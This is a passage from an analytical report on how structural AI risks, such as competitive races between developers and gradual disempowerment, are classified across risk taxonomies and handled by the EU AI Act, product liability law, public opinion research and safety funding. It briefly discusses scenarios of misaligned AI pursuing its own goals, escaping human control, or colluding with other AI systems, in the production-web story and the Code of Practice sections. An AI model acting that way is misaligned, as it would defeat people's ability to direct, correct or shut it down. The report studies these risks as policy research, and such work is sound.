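| All risks coded by cause | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Competitive dynamics | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| Governance failure | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Power centralisation | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Risks from many interacting AI systems | 6% | 66% | 28% |

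These are percentages of descriptions, so they show how often writers blame people or machines, not how dangerous the risks are. Some are also based on few entries. Competitive dynamics makes up about 1 per cent of the database, and its shares are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 entries. Recoding one entry would then move a share by about five points.

According to the repository's description of the subdomain, regulators fall behind partly because AI systems change quickly and make decisions that are hard to trace. An author who emphasises those features might well present AI as the cause of a governance failure. The coders also discarded some entries about governance. One earlier list contained only the words "Governance - Regulation", without explaining how regulation was a risk, so they left it out.

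### Coding the production web

Slattery and colleagues told coders to record each risk as its author presented it, without inferring anything. Coders also had to choose one option in each causal field and the single most relevant subdomain. Critch's production web, in which automated companies compete until they use up what people need to live, shows how much these rules leave to the coder's judgment.

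| Field | One reasonable choice | Other reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Other, because Critch thought it did not matter much who took each step | Human, because directors gave up their meetings with the automated chief executive; or AI, because automated companies consumed the oxygen |
| Intent | Unintentional, because nobody expected extinction | Intentional, because the AI had warned the directors that its decisions would match their wishes less closely |
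| Timing | Post-deployment, because the harm comes from software in use | Other, because competition also affects how developers build the software |
| Subdomain | Competitive dynamics | Governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, loss of human agency, or risks from many interacting systems |

The table allows 60 combinations, though some make more sense than others. Critch's own telling does not settle which to choose, because he told the story in several ways. In the first version, the companies' AI systems were imperfectly aligned, which supports choosing "AI". In his later account, the chief executive obeyed its instructions throughout, which supports "human".

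"Other" seems the safest answer for the entity, but it loses information. It covers both risks that arise from people and AI together and risks whose author never said who was responsible, so a reader who counts the "other" entries can't tell Critch's argument from one that left responsibility unstated. Because an intention has to belong to someone, choosing "other" also makes intent harder to code.

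The subdomain matters most in practice. If a coder files the story under competitive dynamics, a company's risk team may pass it to whoever handles public policy, whereas a story filed under "AI pursuing its own goals" may go to the safety engineers. One person coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would code new risks consistently. They also accept that assigning risks to either humans or AI simplifies cases in which the two interact.

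### Where other schemes put the race

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives competition a more prominent place. It names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It describes AI races as an environmental cause, as opposed to a terrorist's intentions or a machine's internal workings. The section on races covers armies and companies, and includes the possibility that people become dependent on an automated economy. Its remedies include safety regulation and international coordination.

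*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks into three main categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Systemic risks include mass unemployment, concentrated power and people's growing dependence on AI. The paper puts competitive pressure outside all three categories, in a group of "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. This group also includes coordination failures, corporate indifference and accidents, although other schemes treat accidents as a main category.

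This arrangement splits a structural catastrophe in two, listing the pressure as an amplifier and the result as a systemic risk. It works well when a race leads a company to skip a test and release a flawed model, because the race then amplifies a separate danger. It works less well for the later version of the production web, where competition between obedient systems itself causes the damage. Grey and Segerie retell the production web in an appendix as one of two detailed forecasts. They also say that responsibility for systemic risks is so diffuse that the usual ways of holding people accountable are inadequate.

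The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Pressure to move quickly appears mainly in the part on risk management, as a reason developers may neglect precautions, so a government that read only the chapters on risks could miss it.

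*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October 2026, treats competitive deployment and organisational failure as separate pathways, alongside autonomous misalignment and harmful human use. It argues that these pathways need not share causes or safeguards, so evidence for one does not establish another. It also defines a gap that can affect all of them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the equation is only a way of thinking about the problem. If capability grew by three points on some common scale and control grew by one, the gap would widen by two. One person could blame the fast growth of AI and another the slow growth of control, and the equation would fit both explanations equally well.

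| Scheme | Place of the race | Place of its slow results, such as lost human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | A subdomain of socioeconomic harm | Other subdomains |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of four sources of catastrophe | The same source |
| Grey and Segerie | An amplifier of every risk | Systemic risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mainly an obstacle to managing risk | Systemic risks |
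| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | One of several pathways | A possible endpoint, if the loss is permanent |

The five schemes mostly treat competition as dangerous, but they differ on whether to list it alongside its effects. A company that used one of them as a checklist could complete it without considering how its own release schedule affects its rivals.

### Whom experts hold responsible

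The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which researchers also asked 272 experts who should act. The survey ran in three rounds in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan, and used the repository's 24 subdomains. The experts placed competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harm over the next five years. In an MIT Sloan article, Peter Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", which would make it a risk factor in Ord's sense.

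The survey divided responsibility into three parts, each similar to a test in this report. Obligation (who ought to lead) resembles the norm test, capability (who has the skills and resources) resembles the remedy test, and causal influence (who contributes to the harm) is closest to the but-for test. The experts gave primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the bodies that make or enforce rules. They judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable.

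They also estimated that, even with practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks would have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, including power centralisation but not competitive dynamics. "Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it could fall far short of extinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative concludes that structural problems may be hard to solve with guardrails on AI models alone, and also suggests competition policy, labour protections and international coordination.

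### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 attaches legal duties to one of these headings. It regulates *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many kinds of task, and imposes extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using their models, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

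In finance, "systemic risk" usually means that one failure could bring down a whole system. Article 3(65) of the Act gives the term a different meaning, with three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
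- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the companies that build on it and their customers.

Many structural harms could meet the second and third conditions, but the first, that the harm comes specifically from what models can do, is harder to meet. Capable models replacing a large part of the workforce would arguably meet it. A race between developers is harder to fit, because it is a pattern of behaviour among companies and not a capability of any model.

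The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify other risks, they must consider broad types of risk, including risks to society as a whole, and decide which meet the Act's definition. An appendix gives examples to consider, including risks to economic security, risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power.

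The experts narrowed the list as they drafted it. Their first draft, in November 2024, named six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four were compulsory, and other risks were listed separately for "potential consideration". Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that addressing serious risks to rights and democracy was now voluntary for providers. The final text partly answers this complaint by requiring providers to have a process for identifying further risks, although they make the first judgement about the results.

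The Code therefore partly covers structural harms. A provider has to consider concentration of power but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. A race between developers is not among the four compulsory risks. Gradual disempowerment does not clearly fall under "loss of control" either. The Code uses that term for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but in the version of disempowerment that most worries Kulveit and colleagues, each model may still obey its owner.

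The main reason for this selection is the Act's definition. Under the Code, the link to high-impact capabilities is essential, and the Act's preamble cites dangers that international discussions had already emphasised, such as weapons, cyberattacks and failures of control. But the Code also covers a model's surroundings, since its list of sources of risk includes interactions with other AI systems and a model's tendency to collude with them.

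The nuclear scenario falls outside the Act for another reason. It does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not cover software built only to find an enemy's submarines.

### Why the duty fits one company better than five

The AI Act in effect applies a remedy test by placing the duty on the company that can change the model. This is sensible for some risks. If a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, its provider can find this through testing, train the model to refuse, and show the results to an inspector. An attacker may still use a rival's model, but the provider has reduced the danger from its own.

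A harm that several companies cause together is different, because one company may be unable to prevent it. In an invented example, a country can cope if AI replaces up to 10 per cent of its workers in a year, and five providers each sell a model that replaces 3 per cent. Each provider correctly finds that the country could cope with its model alone, but together the models replace 15 per cent. If one provider withdraws and its customers go back to employing people, the total falls to 12 per cent, which is still too much. If the customers switch to the other four models, it stays at 15.

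A provider in this example cannot do its duty well alone. It does not know how many workers the other providers expect to replace, and an agreement with them to sell less could break competition law. It also has no control over unemployment benefits or taxes, which might help the workers more than any change to the model.

The European Commission is better placed because its AI Office can request information from all five companies. If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, it can require a provider to take precautions or withdraw a model. But it would still have to decide which of the five similar companies to restrict. A legislature could tax automation or pay for retraining without making that choice.

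The Act can still weaken a race that its definition leaves out. Its duties apply to every provider that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies, so a careful company loses less business to careless ones there. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's argument for not pausing alone is weaker against a precaution that the law requires of everyone, but it remains as strong where rivals stay out of the European market or a company wants to do more than the law requires.

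### Product liability when nothing malfunctions

People who suffer harm may also be able to claim compensation. The EU has had strict product liability since 1985, so a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that its maker was careless. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software, and therefore AI systems, in its definition of a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

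A product can be defective even if it works as its designers intended, because the test is whether it provides the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. For example, Uber's software followed its design when it ruled out hard braking because a collision was unavoidable. If a company sold a car with that rule, a court might well find the design defective. The court would also consider how the product behaves when people connect it to other products, if the maker could have foreseen this. An AI agent that is safe alone but dangerous in combination with other common agents might therefore be defective too.

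The Directive also gives companies little room to blame competition. A maker's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's conduct contributed to the damage. A company can sometimes avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that its competitors ignored the same problem.

However, the Directive gives nobody a claim if every product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, no matter how bad the combined result is. A claim requires a norm violation, here an unsafe product, and a causal link to the damage. In the employment example, five models did what their buyers wanted and none was unsafe.

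The workers would face other obstacles. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for purely economic loss. They can therefore recover wages lost to an injury from a defective robot, but not wages lost because a reliable robot replaced them. Slow harms are also subject to a time limit, since the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear.

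Having many possible defendants is a smaller problem, because courts have dealt with it before. In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court considered the claims of women harmed because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not prove whose tablets their mothers had taken, but the court allowed them to claim their whole loss from any one of the producers that had sold the drug. Similar reasoning could help the victims of many similar AI systems. However, each DES producer had sold a defective product, so the ruling offers no help where no company was at fault.

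Victims could try to prove negligence under national law instead. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, though it would still have required somebody to be at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The remaining option is to sue a government for failing to act. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women who argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Switzerland produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, and no single polluter could have prevented the heatwaves that endangered the women. The court held that the state still had to do its part, and criticised it for not setting a carbon budget, a limit on total future emissions.

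This is the closest legal precedent for treating a structural harm as a governance failure, but it would be hard to extend to AI at present. The judges could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had already accepted, whereas nobody has established how much automation a society can absorb or how fast developers can safely race each other.

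## The name "AI risk" and where attention and money go

Such a lawsuit over AI would need research, and whether anyone does that research depends partly on what funders and researchers think "AI risk" covers. People were already arguing about the name in April 2012, when the computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Against "AI risk"* on the forum LessWrong.

Dai asked why LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, an early research group on the dangers of AI, concentrated on one scenario, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself and destroys civilisation. He listed five others:

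- a disaster involving biotechnology or nanotechnology
- a "Malthusian" future in which uploads (software copies of human minds) multiply until they can barely earn enough to keep running
- a highly destructive war
- harmful ideas that spread among people or their successors and displace their values
- rule by a single upload that settles into a form much worse than what was possible

The institute's strategy series was titled "AI Risk and Opportunity". Dai found it strange to assume, "before the analysis even begins", that all the risks and opportunities must involve AI. He also thought that focusing on one way the world might end made the group look like a doomsday cult.

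Some of the scenarios on his list could happen without a culprit. In the Malthusian one, each upload can copy itself because the copy will earn a living, and together the copies drive wages down to the cost of running them. That would be a structural catastrophe much like Critch's production web.

Carl Shulman, who would challenge Critch's story nine years later, replied that most of the list already counted as AI risk. He said that uploads are artificial intelligences by standard definitions, and that it makes sense to include changes in the values of humanity's successors. He did not count biotechnology, but he had studied it and the other remaining dangers and judged that none was as large and as neglected as AI risk. Governments and Bill Gates, for example, were already paying attention to biological threats. Shulman thought that including every danger and "the kitchen sink" would suit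 a grand overview but was unnecessary in an introduction to a neglected subject.

Dai then cited a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, in a book for fairly general readers. The chapter treated scanning and upgrading human brains as an alternative to AI, and mentioned none of the three scenarios that Shulman counted as AI risks. Dai asked whether many people understood "AI risk" more narrowly than Shulman did, and whether newcomers would conclude from the institute's public material that it focused on a narrow range of scenarios, and Shulman answered "Yes."

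Nobody in the discussion found a better name. Shulman thought "Singularity" suggested a sudden takeover even more strongly than "AI" did. Someone proposed "Threats and Opportunities Associated With Profound Sociotechnological Change", which covers everything on Dai's list but is too long for everyday use.

Dai's last objection matters most for structural catastrophes. He thought "AI risk" brought to mind physics experiments that might blow up the world, so AI researchers would consider their work acceptable if it was unlikely to destroy the Earth immediately. In his view, the real problem was how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, and progress that left less time to solve that problem without helping to solve it was harmful, even if the system itself was safe. When another participant gave the example of a superhuman theorem-prover with no goals in the real world, Dai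 asked what would happen if somebody used its design to build a system that did have such goals. The danger then comes from the combined work of many people, and a safety check on each system could miss it.

### Too narrow or too broad

A narrow name could hide structural causes. Someone who pictures a machine escaping from its makers may never ask why the directors in Critch's story stopped meeting their automated chief executive. The name could also draw effort to technical fixes even when people see the structural causes. A funder may understand competition and still look for engineers, because the problem has "AI" in its name and engineers build AI.

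People can also stretch "AI risk" to cover every social problem. If AI spreads through most industries, unemployment, monopoly, propaganda and loneliness will all have some connection with it, and managers of an "AI risk" fund will find it hard to reject any proposal. The MIT repository's definition is already broad enough to allow this. Telling people that the term includes markets and arms races would correct the narrow picture that Dai complained about, but each addition makes the term less useful for choosing between projects.

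### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

The best experimental evidence about attention concerns a related complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public debate about risk, notes that the *Washington Post* published a similar criticism a week later.

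Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran online experiments in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants from the company Prolific's panel of paid volunteers and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

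Each group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

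The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising AI's perceived capability of causing it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

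| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

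Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one from February is statistically significant. The decrease in May is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These results count against the idea that frightening headlines use up people's capacity for worry. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, while a parliament has limited time for debate and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites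 an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Hoes claimed only that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

The experiments also don't test whether the name matters. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with present harms, and a structural catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into either group. For example, they counted job losses as an immediate harm, but widespread job losses could be an early stage of gradual disempowerment. A direct test would describe the same disaster to everyone, call it an "AI risk" for half of them and a "governance failure" for the rest, and ask who should prevent it.

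Campaigners have a practical interest in whether structural catastrophes count as AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people. They work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have experience of persuasion but also a stake in the result. If they are right, the public may respond more readily to the early signs of some structural dangers than to "AI risk" in the narrow sense.

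*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* generalizes from Hoes and Gilardi's work to argue that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false, though it accepts that some worries do displace others. That may be a good rule for public opinion, but applying it to spending would require separate evidence.

### Counting people and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Part of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations. By the 2025 estimates, non-technical work has about 45% of the staff.

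Structural work has no category of its own in McAleese's tables. The closest are "multi-agent alignment", with 11 people, and "lock-in risk", the danger that a bad arrangement becomes permanent, with two. Together they are about 2 per cent of the technical total. But McAleese gives each organisation only one category within a table, so people who study structural causes may appear under almost any heading. For example, he lists David Krueger's group of 15 under "RL safety", a branch of machine-learning research, although Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

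The totals are also rough, because McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader inferred from McAleese's revisions to his earlier numbers that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

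The bulletin does not divide the money between technical, governance and structural work, and it is hard to tell what Coefficient's share includes. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That description might exclude policy work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff describe a similar sum for 2026 as "AI grantmaking", which might include policy work. Manifund describes the billion as money for catastrophic risks, which might cover dangers unrelated to AI.

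Individual grants are easier to compare. Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. According to Manifund, five funders together offered up to $10 million in 2026 for multi-agent safety research, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact.

Other funders put structural work under different headings. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin lists concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on social behaviour among its topics. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* places "post-AGI governance" (how to govern a world that already has human-level AI) under AI governance. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, calls its programme "AI resilience" and is developing its economic work separately. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invites projects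 in "technical AI governance", so the line between technical work and governance is also blurred.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's database of grants and events up to June 2026, separates governance from technical safety. It records governance grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Such categories can mislead, because a list of grants misses research that companies pay for themselves, including much of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The database records only about $1 million in interpretability grants, whereas McAleese counts 40 people in that category at Anthropic alone.

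A more basic difficulty is that these sources mostly sort work by method, not by the kind of danger it addresses. Any kind of danger, including structural catastrophe, can call for both technical and governance work.

| Danger | Technical work | Governance work |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training a model to refuse help with weapons | Requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Accident | Interpretability | Reviewing a safety plan before a road test |
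| Structural catastrophe | Designing ways for rival AI systems to bargain | Negotiating a treaty or a common waiting period |

No published total covers only the bottom row. A large governance budget could go entirely to preventing misuse, and part of a technical budget could pay for the bargaining research that Critch recommended.

If technical work receives most of the money, the name may not be the reason. Coefficient says it is offering larger budgets for computing power and higher salaries to compete for talent, so a technical project can cost far more than a policy paper. Policy work also faces obstacles. Manifund reports that the departing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund attributed its closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects.

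### Restricting companies or strengthening society

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) that the most urgent disagreements about AI policy depend on whether people think AI is a normal technology. He admired Narayanan and Kapoor's case that it is, and noted that economic growth was average and US unemployment was below 5 per cent.

In a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also thought AI was unusual because it can develop abilities that surprise even its developers. They quote him as writing that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", which would keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They take this as support for such regulations but find him vague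 about which ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts activity because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The more of these signs an intervention shows, the more justification they think it needs.

They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading might have to license models, restrict open releases and keep tightening the rules.

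Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, defenders responded mainly by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and repairing it faster. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA would help against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition could be painful, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

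Kapoor and Narayanan's argument concerns misuse, and parts of it do not apply to structural catastrophe. In a misuse case, the attacker is the main culprit, so a restriction on the company burdens someone else. In a race between developers, the developers' own haste contributes to the danger. Even when discussing misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan refer to "the companies that create these risks". Amodei's proposed waiting period would show only one of the three signs, precaution, because it would restrict the companies in the race and Congress would have to pass it in the normal way.

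The concern about burdening the wrong people applies better to gradual disempowerment. Employers, ministries and customers make most of the decisions to delegate work to AI, so restricting what developers may sell would burden them for choices that others mostly make. A tax on automated work would fall more directly on the people making those choices.

How much leaks matter also depends on the harm. An attacker needs only one capable model, so restricting nine out of ten may achieve little. Job losses depend on how widely companies use AI, so an incomplete restriction could still slow them if customers don't all switch to the unrestricted model. A single company outside the agreement could still cause any disaster that takes only one developer.

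Resilience works well in the nuclear scenario, where decoys, quieter submarines and direct lines between leaders would help without any agreement to limit AI. It is less promising when institutions are themselves giving up control. Network owners wanted to keep attackers out, so they had a reason to use programs that find software flaws far faster than people, and these became important defensive tools even though attackers could download them too. But in the scenarios described by Critch and by Kulveit and colleagues, the companies and ministries that would have to defend human influence gain an advantage by giving it up.

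A government could still prepare, for example by keeping officials who can do essential work without AI, or by protecting food and water supplies from automated companies. But it would pay for these measures while its rivals saved money, so governments might need common rules to become resilient, even though resilience was supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

### Handing the problem to governments

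Calling the problem a "governance failure" can misdirect effort too, if the problem is then left to institutions without the expertise, authority or urgency to solve it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that accumulated vetoes and procedures have weakened the American government's ability to act. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of their debate supported, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

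Governments also have few specialists. In 2025, McAleese counted about 10 people at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and 50 at the European AI Office. Those teams may have grown since, but Anthropic moved more people to security and safeguards during its November 2026 delay than he had counted at both offices.

Public bodies may also lack a mandate for structural problems. In 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats the British change as a real shift of attention towards cyberattacks by autonomous systems. Neither "security" nor "standards" clearly covers a race between companies or a decline in people's economic influence. Those subjects might fall to a competition authority or a labour ministry, which probably has few staff who can judge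 what AI systems will soon be able to do.

Foundations can act much faster than governments. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation about it. Arizona had not changed its general rules on testing 20 months after the Uber crash. Legislatures have good reason to take longer, because their rules bind people who never agreed to them, but slowness is a serious weakness if the danger grows within months.

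The label could also discourage private funders. In his 2012 reply to Dai, Shulman saw little value in adding a few voices to struggles over politics and values, which already attracted massive investment. He thought it more promising to influence how and when decisive technologies arrive. If a structural catastrophe is described as another political failure, a funder might assume it already gets plenty of attention and money, even if hardly anyone is working on the particular rule that could prevent it.

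Some funding depends on a project's connection with AI. The Transformative AI Fund supports nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, and Coefficient's call for new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A plan for better crisis communication between Washington and Beijing would therefore have a better chance with these funders as a response to AI-assisted submarine tracking than as ordinary diplomacy. The diplomatic version might still find support from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and has a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy.
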